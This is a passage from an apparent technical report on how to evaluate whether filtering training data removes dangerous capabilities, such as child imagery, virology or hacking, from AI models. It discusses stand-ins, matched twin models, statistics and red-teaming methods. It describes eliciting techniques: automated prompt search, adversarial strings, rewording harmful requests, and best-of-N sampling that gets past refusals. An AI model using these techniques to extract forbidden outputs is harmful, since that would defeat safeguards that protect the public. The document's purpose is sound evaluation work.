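Testing several stand-ins can show which differences between a stand-in and the real target affect the result. An evaluator testing a model trained without children could ask for a child wearing glasses, a child in a beekeeping suit and a child shaking hands with an adult. The handshake adds a physical relation between two people, which is harder for image models to generate than an added object. If the filtered model did much worse relative to its twin on the handshake than on the glasses, the evaluator would have reason to doubt that the glasses result applies to targets involving more than one person. The evaluator should choose all the stand-ins in advance and report every result, because a developer could otherwise publish only the results where the filter did well.

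Authorized testers could eventually check which stand-ins work by testing the same models on the real target and a set of harmless stand-ins. They could then publish how closely the success rates matched, without releasing any images or prompts, and other researchers could use the stand-ins that best predicted results for the real target. The UK power seems broad enough for this, since it covers activities "in connection with" testing whether a technology can create prohibited material.

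Another option is to test the component concepts separately. According to Mithani, Thorn holds that a model able to draw both a child and a nude adult can produce sexual images of children. The rule is cautious, since models sometimes fail to combine things they can draw separately. Most general-purpose image generators trained on unfiltered web data would probably fail this test. But it lets a developer find a serious weakness without asking for anything illegal.

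If a model rarely generates one part of a combined concept, that limits how often it can generate the combination. An image that shows a child and something else is still an image of a child, so if the best available prompts produce a child in only 1 image in 1,000, combined images should be no more common. This limit holds only if the evaluator has found the best prompts, and it applies only to the unmodified model.

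### Raters and images of real people

A harmless stand-in spares raters from having to look at abuse images, but a model trained on web data that contains sexual images may still produce one in response to an innocent prompt. If that image shows a child, it could be illegal even though nobody asked for it. Evaluators who train their own models can reduce this risk by choosing datasets without sexual content. Those testing someone else's model should run an automatic nudity check before anyone sees the images and get legal advice in advance on how to handle any it flags. They should also report how many images the check withheld, because discarding them without a record would distort the success rate.

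Raters should know what they might see and be free to stop without losing pay. These protections matter even more in direct tests, where the images can cause lasting distress. AISI says it will work with the Home Office and outside experts on protections for researchers as part of the conditions for authorized testing.

Testing whether a model can learn a particular person's likeness raises the question of consent. Creţu and colleagues needed children their models did not know, because a model would not know most children an offender might target. They searched the web for eight images of three child actors, aged 8 to 10, who had become famous only after the training data was collected, and confirmed that the models could not draw them from their names alone. They then made the models generate pictures of these children wearing glasses. The pictures were harmless, but they showed real children,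 who are too young to give full consent themselves.

Using adult volunteers would solve the consent problem but not test a child filter, because the model would still have learned from plenty of adult faces. The evaluator could instead ask adults for unpublished photographs of themselves as children. These adults can consent, and the model is very unlikely to have seen the pictures. The photographs would need to be recent enough that film grain or old-fashioned clothes did not make the task harder. The evaluator should delete both the photographs and the fine-tuned model after the test.

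## Building comparison models

A filtered model may fail a test of drawing a child in a beekeeping suit because it is too small or bad at drawing in general, or because the raters are too strict. Its failure is evidence about the filter only if a similar model trained without the filter passes the same test.

Early in their work on filtering medical text, Rathi and Radford tried exam questions on their smaller models, but even the unfiltered ones were too weak to show whether filtering had any effect. Models with 1.8 billion parameters trained on ordinary web pages still did poorly, so the researchers switched to educational pages, which contain more biomedical text. If they had tested only filtered models on the first dataset, they could easily have attributed the low medical scores to the filter.

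### The unfiltered twin

The best comparison is a model trained on the unfiltered data, with the same architecture, training settings, starting parameters and data order as the filtered model. How hard a concept is to generate depends on the dataset and the training method, so Creţu and colleagues report the difference between the two models.

Matching the starting parameters and data order matters because two training runs that differ only in these produce slightly different models. An evaluator can measure this variation by training a second unfiltered model from different starting parameters. If the two unfiltered models differ by three points on a test, a two-point drop in the filtered model is no evidence that the filter worked.

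Training length is harder to match because a filter shrinks the dataset, so the filtered and unfiltered models can't have both the same number of training steps and the same number of passes over the data. If a filter removes 27% of the images and the number of steps stays the same, the model sees each remaining image about 37% more often. If the number of passes stays the same, the filtered model gets less training overall, which could lower its scores on everything and make the filter look more effective. Maiwald and colleagues trained every protein model for 150,000 steps, whatever the filter had removed.

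When a filter removes a large part of the data, the evaluator should also train a third model on a dataset with the same number of examples removed at random. GLIDE's developers lacked such a model. One would also have been useful for CC3M, since most of the images that Creţu's group removed were false alarms.

The unfiltered model's training data may also include the test material. Maiwald and colleagues set aside the protein sequences they would use to measure prediction error, then removed close relatives of those sequences from the training data. The unfiltered models therefore could not score well just by memorizing near-copies.

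### Positive and negative controls

A positive control is a model known to have the capability, and a negative control is one known to lack it. If a test can't distinguish between them, it can't be used to judge a filter.

The unfiltered twin can serve as the positive control if it does well on the test. Otherwise, the evaluator needs a stronger model. For example, government evaluators in Britain and the United States tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, an open-weight language model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, so K3's score reflects its own limits and not an impassable step in the test.

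A negative control shows how high a model can score without the capability. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, scored 46% on a biology test by always choosing the longest answer. For images, an evaluator could mix the tested model's pictures with pictures from a model that can't draw people, such as the filtered GLIDE. The share of the control pictures in which raters reported a child would show how often they see children who aren't there.

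With both controls, the evaluator can express the filter's effect as a share of the ability that was there to remove. Let u be the unfiltered twin's score, f the filtered model's score and g the negative control's score. The share removed is

(u − f) / (u − g).

Suppose the unfiltered twin scores 45% on a four-choice exam, the filtered model 30% and the negative control 25%. The filter has lowered the score by 15 points and removed three-quarters of the measurable ability, because the twin led the control by only 20 points. If the twin had scored 85%, the same drop would have removed a quarter.

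### When a full-size twin costs too much

Few developers will train a large commercial model twice, once with filtering and once without. A cheaper option is to train pairs of small models, as Creţu's group did because it could not afford the tens of thousands of GPU-hours that the original Stable Diffusion models took. The group chose a scale at which the unfiltered models could still draw recognizable children. The researchers expect filtering to have a similar effect on newer designs, since it changes only the data, but they did not train any models with those designs.

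Comparing a single pair of small models can be misleading. Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering significantly reduced the ability to predict the effects of mutations in viral proteins only in their models with 650 million and 3 billion parameters. A developer who had stopped at 150 million parameters might have concluded that the filter did not affect this ability.

It is safer to train pairs at several sizes and plot a scaling curve, which shows how scores change with model size or training compute. The developer can extend the curve for the unfiltered models to estimate what a full-size twin would have scored. The estimate becomes less reliable further beyond the largest model trained, and it may fail for an ability that appears abruptly, as the ability to produce some combinations did in Okawa and colleagues' experiments with colored shapes.

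A twin takes less compute to train if the developer filters only the data for the later stages of training, because both models can start from the same pretrained model and the developer repeats only the stages that differ. This comparison does not show what filtering the pretraining data would have achieved.

Comparing the filtered model with an earlier one takes almost no work, but it is the least reliable option because developers usually change many things between versions, as Stability AI did with Stable Diffusion 2.0.

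### Expressing the loss as a compute slowdown

A drop in test score is hard to compare across tests, so Rathi and Radford converted the filter's effect into computation. Their compute slowdown measures how much less training an unfiltered model would need to be equally bad at medicine. They calculated it in four steps:

1. Train unfiltered models of several sizes and measure each one's prediction error on medical papers.
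2. Plot error against training compute, using logarithmic scales for both, and join the points with straight lines.
3. Find the filtered model's error on this plot, and read off the compute at which an unfiltered model would have the same error.
4. Divide the compute used to train the filtered model by that number.

If the points fall on a single straight line, the unfiltered models' error is L = A × C^(−β), where C is the compute and A and β are constants. An unfiltered model then reaches the filtered model's error, L_f, at the compute

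C* = (A / L_f)^(1/β),

and the slowdown is S = C / C*.

For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, filtering whole documents gave a compute slowdown of about 30 times, and replacing medical tokens with a blank marker gave one of more than 7,000 times. The researchers increased training data in proportion to model size, so compute grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. The slowdowns therefore imply that the document-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and the token-filtered model about as well as one with 21 million.

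The smallest models in the study had 61 million parameters, so the figure of 7,000 seems to depend on extending the line below the tested range. The ratio is also very sensitive to small changes in error, because error falls slowly as compute grows. If β were 0.05, a 30-fold slowdown would mean an error 19% higher than the twin's, and a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean an error 56% higher. The 7,000-fold slowdown is strong evidence that token filtering worked better, but not that it worked more than 200 times better.

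Prediction error may also make token filtering look more effective than it is. Token filtering keeps a model from practicing the same predictions it is later tested on, so the model could score badly even if it had learned some medicine from context. Rathi and Radford therefore also gave their largest models medical exams, on which the filtered ones scored close to chance. When asked common health questions, the token-filtered models still used medical words but almost always used them wrongly, for example by describing bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Rathi and Radford report a tenfold drop in correctness in one place and a drop of up to twentyfold in another, while document filtering caused a smaller drop.

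Fine-tuning tests separately measure how much work it takes to restore the ability. A 7,000-fold slowdown does not mean that restoring it would take 7,000 times as much work as creating it.

### A widening gap does not mean falling ability

Rathi and Radford found that the slowdown grew with model size and concluded that filtering becomes more effective at scale. Maiwald and colleagues found a similar pattern in protein models. Their filtered models had trained without any viral proteins. They had each model rank mutations by their effect on a protein, then compared its ranking with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The table shows how much the average correlation rose from the smallest models (8 million parameters) to the largest (3 billion).

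| Proteins | Gain without filter | Gain with filter | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 | 36% |
| Nonviral | 0.232 | 0.231 | 99% |

The 36% estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%) because only 31 of the laboratory datasets covered viral proteins. But the filtered models clearly gained less on viral proteins than the unfiltered models did.

At 3 billion parameters, the filtered model's correlation for viral proteins was 0.124 below that of its unfiltered twin. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered models gained 0.125 more than the filtered ones, so the two smallest models must have been almost level. The filtered models also improved with size, and the largest did better on this viral task than the smallest unfiltered model. A developer who moved from the small filtered model to the large one would release more of the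 unwanted ability, even though the filter had a much larger effect on the large model.

The same thing can happen with the compute slowdown. Suppose that the filtered models' error also follows a straight line on the logarithmic plot, with constants A_f and β_f, and call the unfiltered constants A_u and β_u. The slowdown is then

S = (A_f / A_u)^(1/β_u) × C^(1 − β_f/β_u).

When filtered models improve more slowly than unfiltered ones, β_f is smaller than β_u and the slowdown grows with compute. If β_u were 0.05 and β_f were 0.03, ten times as much compute would multiply the slowdown by 2.5 and cut the filtered model's error on the forget domain by about 7%.

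This helps to explain an apparent disagreement with Creţu and colleagues, who expect filtered image models to generate images of children more easily as datasets grow. A filter with a fixed miss rate leaves more images of children in a larger dataset, and a model trained on more data generalizes better. They describe their results on CC3M, the smaller dataset, as an upper limit on the difficulty. Their query budget for a child wearing glasses was slightly lower on LAION-Face, the larger dataset.

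Creţu's group measures how hard it is to make the filtered model produce the concept, while Rathi and Radford measure how far that model lags behind its unfiltered counterpart. Their findings can both be right, because a filtered model can improve while falling further behind. The first measure helps a developer judge whether a model is safe to release, and the second helps them judge whether the filter was worthwhile.

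The effect of scale probably also depends on the type of ability. The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models can keep widening only while the unfiltered model has room to improve. A model can get much better at predicting medical papers, but an image model that already draws a child wearing glasses on nearly every attempt can't improve much, so the filtered model will catch up if it keeps improving. As models get larger, filtering may therefore work better for detailed knowledge than for simple visual concepts, although nobody has trained matched pairs of filtered and unfiltered image models at enough sizes to check.

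### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot supplied a rare comparison from industry in October 2026 when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its Kimi blog describes as K3 with substantially more post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as post-training grew, although nobody had set out to teach it this. The company traced the skill to security material in the data for an intermediate training stage and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. It removed both for the open-weight release and kept the general coding tasks.

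Moonshot measured the effect of the removal with an in-house benchmark of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. A model solved a task if it produced a working attack within three attempts. Constantin (2026) reports the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. The older K3 solved 33.3%, and V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model from the rival Chinese company DeepSeek, solved 85.7%.

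A version of K3.1 Pro trained without the removal is a much better comparison for the released model than K3 is. Hacking ability more than doubled from K3 to the released model, which might suggest that the removal had failed completely, but K3.1 Pro had also improved at much else. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, lists Moonshot's other internal results, including a rise from 8.9 to 37.0 on a test of business tasks. Additional post-training raised the hacking score by 57.2 points without the removal and by 47.7 with it, which suggests that removing the data lowered the score by 9.5 points. The released model kept about 83% of the gain.

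Even the 9.5 points may be partly due to chance. All four scores exactly match a benchmark of 21 tasks, with 19, 17, 7 and 18 solved. If so, the released model solved only two fewer tasks than the version without the removal. The 95% confidence intervals would be 71% to 97% for the version without the removal and 60% to 92% for the released model, so the experiment could not rule out that the removal had no effect. The scores would also fit a benchmark of 42 tasks, and the difference could still be due to chance. But K3's score is far too low for chance to explain.

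Allowing three attempts also makes the models look more alike. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, success rates of 90.5% and 81% would correspond to about 54% and 43% on a single attempt. Reporting single-attempt rates on a larger set of tasks would show the effect of the removal more clearly.

Moonshot's result is also weak evidence about filtering before pretraining. K3.1 Pro started from the same pretrained base as K3, and the company removed security data only from later stages. The model could still draw on whatever it had learned about security in pretraining, and on general programming skill, which the company deliberately kept. The two versions differ only in their security data if Moonshot matched everything else, including the total amount of reinforcement learning after removing the security tasks.

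According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company told reporters that it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a more modest goal than removing the ability. To check whether it met that goal, an evaluator would compare the released model with other models that people can already obtain. By Moonshot's figures, the released model scored just below DeepSeek's open model, and the version without the removal would have scored just above it. With so few tasks, though, the order of the three could easily change if the test were repeated.

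### Checking that the loss is specific

A filter that made a model worse at everything would also lower its score on the filtered concept. The evaluator therefore also has to compare the filtered and unfiltered twins on the retain domain, especially on subjects close to the one removed.

Rathi and Radford found that token filtering slightly reduced their largest models' multiple-choice scores in biology, the nearby subject they wanted to preserve, but did not affect scores in other sciences or non-science subjects. They also gave the models everyday instructions worded much like the health questions, excluding any about medicine. The filtered models handled these about as well as the unfiltered model, so their poor health answers were not due to a general inability to answer questions.

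Maiwald and colleagues also tested whether the effect on nonviral proteins was small enough to ignore. A lack of significant difference may only reflect too little data, so they used an equivalence test, which checks whether any difference lies within a margin chosen as negligible. They measured prediction error in nats, set the margin at 0.02 nats, and tested 3,000 nonviral proteins. The error changed by no more than 0.008 nats at any model size. For comparison, filtering raised the error on viral proteins by roughly 0.4 nats at 650 million parameters.

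At predicting which distant parts of a protein touch, the 3-billion-parameter model trained without viral proteins did 2.8 percentage points worse on viral proteins than an otherwise identical model trained with them, but 0.6 points better on other proteins. The small gain may come from having more capacity left for nonviral proteins.

Average scores can also hide an uneven loss inside the forget domain. Most of the drop in mutation prediction came from one family, the retroviruses. The filtered 3-billion-parameter model's correlation fell by 0.342 for that family, but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. The unfiltered models predicted retrovirus sequences better than those of any other viral family, so the filter had more ability to remove there. Across families, filtering raised prediction error most where the unfiltered model had done best. To make sure this pattern was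 not due to chance, the researchers measured the unfiltered model's performance on half of each family's sequences and the effect of filtering on the other half.

Filtering also worsened predictions of how mutations affect a viral protein's fitness more than predictions of how they affect its stability. The physical rules that hold a protein together apply to all proteins, so a model can learn much about stability from nonviral ones. Evaluators should report results for each subtopic and task, because a developer who quotes only the average may claim protection in areas where the filter had almost no effect.

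Rathi and Radford also tested the concern that filtering makes refusal training harder. They trained their largest chat models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with medical tokens blanked out refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford suggest that the task is easier for a token-filtered model because it only has to tell familiar material from unfamiliar material, rather than judge whether a familiar kind of text is harmful.

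Some side effects of filtering an image model's training data are easy to miss. Creţu and colleagues found that filtering out children changed the images models produced from prompts for "playground", "woman" and "mother". The filtered models made women look older, but an evaluator who asked raters only whether each picture showed a woman would have missed this, because the answer was yes for both the filtered and unfiltered models.

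Standard image-quality scores mostly failed to show these effects. They usually average over thousands of varied pictures, measuring how realistic the pictures look as a group or how well they match their prompts. If one prompt in a thousand asks for a playground, a model could lose the ability to generate playgrounds and its average score would barely change. The scores can also miss a shift toward older-looking mothers, because those pictures are as realistic as pictures of young mothers and match the word "mother" just as well.

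Finding such effects requires separate tests of related concepts. The evaluator can identify the words most overrepresented in the captions of the removed images relative to the rest of the dataset, then prompt both models for the things those words describe. For a filter that removes children, these might include toys, classrooms and birthday parties. Raters should record whether the requested thing appears, along with age, setting and style, without knowing which model made each picture.

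## Prompting tests and how many samples they need

An evaluator can prompt the filtered model and its unfiltered twin for a stand-in concept and count how often each produces it. A single success from the filtered model can disprove the claim that the concept was removed, but a failure is harder to interpret because the evaluator may have used the wrong prompts or drawn too few samples.

### From plain requests to automated search

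The evaluator should start with the cheapest test and work up:

1. Plain requests name the concept in everyday words.
2. Varied wording uses synonyms, descriptions, and settings in which the concept usually appears.
3. Worked examples show a language model several questions of the same kind, with correct answers, before the real question.
4. Automated search generates outputs, scores them, and uses the scores to choose the next wording.

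The evaluator should run every test on the unfiltered twin as well, with the same wording. They should also check that no worked example gives away the answer to a test question, since that would supply the knowledge the filter removed.

Creţu and colleagues used 900 prompts that plainly asked for a child wearing glasses but varied the term for the child, the age and the visual style. The caption filter had searched for the terms used in 510 of the prompts. The other 390 used related terms that the filter had ignored, which could still appear in the captions of images it missed. Comparing success rates for the two groups would show whether those captions had helped the model connect words with the appearance of a child.

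In the group's automated search, a language model proposed a new prompt in each round. Other software estimated the ages of the people in the images and checked for glasses, and the language model used this feedback in the next round. Each search ran for 40 rounds of five images and returned one image made with its best prompt.

### Query budgets for a child wearing glasses

The table shows the query budget, which is the number of images needed for a 95% chance of at least one success. It also shows the average age that raters assigned to the children in successful images.

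| Training data | Prompting | Query budget | Average age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered CC3M | Varied wording | 12 | 15.0 |
| Filtered CC3M | Automated search | 9 | 14.6 |
| Filtered LAION-Face | Varied wording | 9 | 15.4 |
| Filtered LAION-Face | Automated search | 7 | 13.9 |

The filter made the stand-in harder to obtain. With varied prompt wording, raters were 2.4 points less confident on a seven-point scale that an image showed a child wearing glasses when it came from the filtered CC3M model than when it came from the unfiltered one. For LAION-Face, the difference was 2.1 points. But generating up to 12 images would delay a user very little.

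The search was less efficient than its budgets suggest, because they count only the one image that each search returned, although each search generated 200. At 5 seconds an image, nine searches on the CC3M model would generate 1,800 images and take two and a half hours, compared with a minute for 12 images made with varied wording. The search does save a person the work of inventing prompts.

Chance could also explain some of the difference between the budgets of 12 and 9. The budget of 12 corresponds to a success rate of about 23%, measured on 900 images, and the budget of 9 to about 30%, measured on 100. If each image counts as one yes-or-no result, the 95% confidence interval is about 11 to 14 for the first budget and about 6 to 13 for the second.

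### Whether an older child counts as partial success

With varied prompt wording, children generated by the filtered models looked 7.9 years older on CC3M and 7.3 years older on LAION-Face than those generated by the unfiltered models, after adjusting for image style and quality. With the automated search, which was designed to lower the apparent age, the gap was still about 6.5 years on both datasets.

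Under the definition the researchers used, a 15-year-old is still a child and a sexual image of one is still abuse material, so the shift does not count as a success. The shift matters more under a definition that considers what offenders want. Creţu and colleagues cite research showing that offenders differ in the ages they prefer, and note that some US states punish images of younger children more severely. They argue that a filter should aim to stop a model from making images that offenders would find useful, since people don't always agree on whether a picture shows a child.

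A developer who wants credit for the shift should write an age limit into the labeling rule before testing and measure the budget for images that meet it. If one in five successful images from the filtered CC3M model showed a child under 10, the budget for such an image would rise from 12 to about 65, or from one minute of computing to five. The shift would count as a serious obstacle only if images of young children were far rarer than one in five.

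The shift also makes the original budgets less certain. Raters can easily recognize a seven-year-old as a child, but they may disagree about whether someone looks 17 or 19. Some of the pictures counted as successes for the filtered models may therefore show people whom many would take for adults.

### Black-box results for language models

O'Brien and colleagues also used prompts to compare filtering with circuit breaking, the unlearning method. They asked biology questions in three ways: alone, after 16 worked examples, and with an added string that an automated search had chosen to raise the score on any question. The search requires access to the model's parameters, but anyone could paste the resulting string into a prompt.

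Filtering did better than circuit breaking when the model rated each answer separately, and on average when the prompt contained the added string. Circuit breaking did better on ordinary multiple-choice questions and after worked examples, although the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one on both. Applying circuit breaking to a filtered model made it resistant to worked examples, with similar results on the other tests.

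Filtering may have lowered multiple-choice scores less than circuit breaking did because it leaves a model's reading and reasoning intact. A filtered model can still compare four choices, notice which one sounds like a textbook answer, and learn from the worked examples what a correct answer looks like. Circuit breaking interferes with these abilities whenever the text is about the forbidden subject. This explanation fits the earlier test, in which filtered models could use a paper's abstract and models with circuit breaking often could not. If it is right, part of circuit breaking's lead comes from blocking good guesses rather than removing more knowledge.

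### Exam shortcuts

A model can guess well on the WMDP-Bio exam without reading the questions. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three other language models scored between 50% and 55% when O'Brien and colleagues showed them only the choices. All three answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly, so the researchers dropped those from the repaired set. The table shows how the 6.9-billion-parameter models scored on each part.

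| Questions | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| The 405 answerable from the choices | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The other 868 | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |

More than half of the strong filter's effect on the full exam came from the 405 questions with shortcuts. Some of those shortcuts probably require knowing biology, since a model that knows the field can recognize the only true statement among the four choices. Dropping these questions reduces the filter's measured effect from 12.9 points to 8.5. But the unfiltered model also scores closer to the 25% expected from guessing, so the filter removes about the same share of its above-chance score, 46% on the full exam and 47% on the repaired set. Scores under the two filters differ by only about seven questions on the repaired set, which could easily be chance.

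The researchers' other repair, having the model rate each answer separately, is called completion-style scoring. For an answer a made of T tokens, the score is the average log probability

(1/T) × Σ log p(a_t | question, a_1, …, a_(t−1)),

and the answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by T stops short answers from winning merely because they contain fewer tokens to predict. The method can't handle questions that require comparing the choices, such as those with "all of the above" as an option, so the researchers excluded 197 of them.

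On the remaining 1,076 questions, the filtered models scored at chance, so the same filter seems to have removed about half of the models' ability by one measure and nearly all of it by the other. The completion-style result is better evidence of what a person without the answer could get from the model, because someone who can supply four candidates that include the correct one already has much of the information. This result, too, is informative only if the unfiltered twin does clearly better.

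A filter could also lower exam scores by removing practice questions from the training data. To check this, the group trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models further on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents that contained none of the forbidden biology. Both gained about two points on the repaired set, and the gap between them stayed just under 10 points. Unfamiliarity with the exam format therefore doesn't explain the weakly filtered model's lower score.

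### Human raters and automatic judges

For their image tests, Creţu and colleagues recruited 1,135 raters online. Each rater saw 12 images from a single experiment, to prevent comparisons between models, and each image received about five ratings. Raters used a scale from −3 to 3 to give their confidence that the image showed a child wearing glasses. Creţu and colleagues defined the success rate r as the share of ratings above zero.

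Averaging the ratings can hide disagreement. A rate of 23% could mean that all raters accept the same 23% of the images, in which case an adversary soon gets a convincing picture. It could also mean that 23% of raters accept each image, so that no picture convinces a majority. This second extreme doesn't describe the study, because the group shows images that raters accepted from every experiment. Still, reporting the budget under stricter rules, such as requiring most raters to be fairly confident, would show how much it depends on borderline pictures.

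Human judgment is too slow for very large tests, so evaluators often use an automatic judge. If the judge detects a share s of real successes and wrongly accepts a share f of failures, the rate it reports is

q = r × s + (1 − r) × f,

and solving for the true rate gives

r = (q − f) / (s − f).

When successes are rare, false alarms can outnumber them. LLaVA-7B, one of the child detectors tested for the filter, wrongly flagged 10.9% of the CC3M photographs that showed people but no child. At the same error rate on generated pictures, false alarms alone would give a query budget of about 26 for a model that can draw adults but never draws a child.

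Automated search makes this problem worse, because a program that looks for high scores will also find the judge's mistakes. In Creţu and colleagues' search, LLaVA-7B had labeled every returned image as a child wearing glasses, so an evaluator who relied on it alone would have counted every completed search as a success. Based on the query budgets, raters appear to have agreed with the label only about 30% of the time on CC3M and 37% on LAION-Face.

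A practical compromise is to have software screen all the outputs and people check the ones it flags. People should also label a random sample of the unflagged outputs, because otherwise the evaluator can't estimate how many successes the software missed.

### What a run of failures shows

Suppose that a model produces n independent samples and none shows the concept. If the true success rate is r, the probability of this result is (1 − r)^n. The 95% upper bound on r is the value at which that probability falls to 5%:

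r_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. After 300 clean samples, r_max is 0.99%, or about 1 in 100. Putting it into the formula for the query budget gives

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r_max) = n.

300 clean samples support a claim that the query budget is at least 300, but not a higher minimum. A model that succeeds once in 150 attempts on average, with a true budget of about 450, still has a 13% chance of producing 300 clean samples. The evaluator's 95% confidence in the bound on r is separate from the adversary's 95% chance of success within the budget.

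One success in 300 samples raises the upper bound on r to 1.6% and lowers the supported budget to about 190. The evaluator must fix n in advance, because someone who keeps sampling until they get a run of 300 with no successes, and reports only that run, can make even a bad model pass.

A judge that misses some successes also weakens the bound. If it detects only a share s of them, a run with no detected successes limits r to about 3/(s × n). With a judge that misses half of the successes, 300 such samples give the same bound as 150 with a perfect judge.

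Testing large budgets takes a lot of computing and human labor. To support a budget of 100,000 images, an evaluator must generate 100,000 clean ones, which takes about six days on one machine at 5 seconds each. If three people judged every image, they would make 300,000 judgments. Confirming directly that a model could resist 20 years of prompting would require generating about 126 million images, which takes as much computing as the attack itself.

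### One good prompt among many bad ones

The bound applies only to the prompts the evaluator sampled, in the proportions used. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 prompts never work and one works half the time. The average success rate is 0.05%, so the evaluator needs 5,990 images, while someone who already knows the working prompt needs five. A test that makes one image from each prompt has a 50% chance of never producing the concept.

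Small changes in wording can greatly change how likely a model is to produce a given kind of output. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ordinary ways, without adding tricks to get around refusals. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. These models had learned to refuse, so the rewording may have avoided a refusal rather than revealed new knowledge. A filtered model that lacks the knowledge should be less sensitive to wording. An evaluator can check this by giving the same rewrites to the filtered model and its unfiltered twin.

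Repeating a prompt tests something different from varying it. Creţu and colleagues tried to generate the Pokémon character Sprigatito with Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose training data did not include it. They used simple prompts and 20 descriptions written by ChatGPT, with five images for each description, and always failed. If the 100 images made from descriptions were independent, they would limit the success rate to about 3%. But if each description either always works or never does, the four repeats add nothing, so there are only 20 trials and up to 14% of similar descriptions could work.

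For m samples from each prompt, statisticians approximate the effective number of independent samples as

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where ρ measures how much more alike two outputs are when they come from the same prompt. With 100 images and five per prompt, this gives 100 when ρ is zero and 20 when ρ is one. An evaluator with a fixed number of samples should therefore spread them over many prompts at first, then sample repeatedly from the most promising ones.

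The evaluator must then measure the best prompt's success rate on fresh samples. Suppose that 40 prompts all have a true rate of 20% and the evaluator makes five images with each. There is a 91% chance that at least one prompt will succeed three or more times, an apparent rate of at least 60%. Reporting that rate would make the filter look much weaker than it is.

Repeated sampling can also find outputs that a single attempt misses. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to each of five language models trained to refuse such requests. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when they took only its most likely answer to each. When they drew 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

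If the automatic judge in that experiment had wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of the requests would have appeared to succeed at least once through false alarms alone. False alarms probably don't explain most of the 74%, because the same judge found a harmful answer for only 17.9% of the requests when it scored another model, Olmo-3-7B. But an evaluator who finds one success in 10,000 samples should always have a person check it.

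### Forecasting rare outputs

Since direct sampling is so expensive, researchers have tried to predict rare outputs from smaller tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate each prompt's own success probability and study how the highest values grow as the number of prompts increases. They found that the best prompt's probability p roughly follows

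−ln p = C × n^(−k),

where n is the number of prompts and C and k are constants. They fit this curve to the ten most successful prompts in a test and extend it to a larger n.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the tenth best works once in 10,000 attempts and the best works once in 1,000. These prompts mark the top 1% and the top 0.1%. Between them, the exponent falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it falls by a quarter each time the number of prompts increases tenfold, it will be 2.25 at 10,000 prompts and 1.69 at 100,000. The best of 100,000 prompts would then work about 2% of the time. Its query budget would be about 145 samples, compared with 2,995 for the best prompt in the original test.

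Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on Claude models with questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They used up to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability for any prompt in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts was too low 72% of the time. A tenfold error is acceptable for deciding whether a risk needs more attention, but it could change a planned sample size from 1,000 to 100.

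Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which software can calculate for a language model without sampling. No equally simple calculation exists for the probability that an image generator will produce "any picture of a child wearing glasses", so the evaluator would have to estimate each prompt's probability by sampling. If every sample failed, there would be no curve to fit. Jones and colleagues tried repeated sampling on a smaller scale with a language model. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the best prompt would succeed more than half the time.

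A related method predicts what happens when an adversary makes many attempts at each of many targets. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that success rates differ between targets and follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. If A_n is the share of targets reached within n attempts, the predicted share after a larger number N is

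A_N ≈ 1 − (1 − A_n) × (n/N)^α,

where a smaller α means that more targets have success rates near zero. If 60% of targets give way within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, then about 84% should give way within 1,000. Assuming the same success rate for every target would predict more than 99.9%. In the researchers' experiments, forecasts for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were wrong by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

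The study also shows why one attempt per target can give a misleading ranking. Against one language model, one attack succeeded less often than another on the first attempt but more often by the fifteenth. An evaluator should therefore compare two filters at the number of attempts that matters for the claim. Feng and colleagues warn that the fitted values describe only the chosen targets and could change with a different set.

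Both forecasting formulas may exaggerate the risk from a filtered model. They predict that the success rate will approach 100% as the number of prompts or attempts grows, which is reasonable for a model that has the knowledge but usually refuses to share it. If a model never learned a fact, its success rate may have a lower ceiling that no change in wording can raise, and it may never produce some targets. Checking the forecasts for a filtered model at 10,000 attempts before extending them to a million would help reveal such a ceiling.

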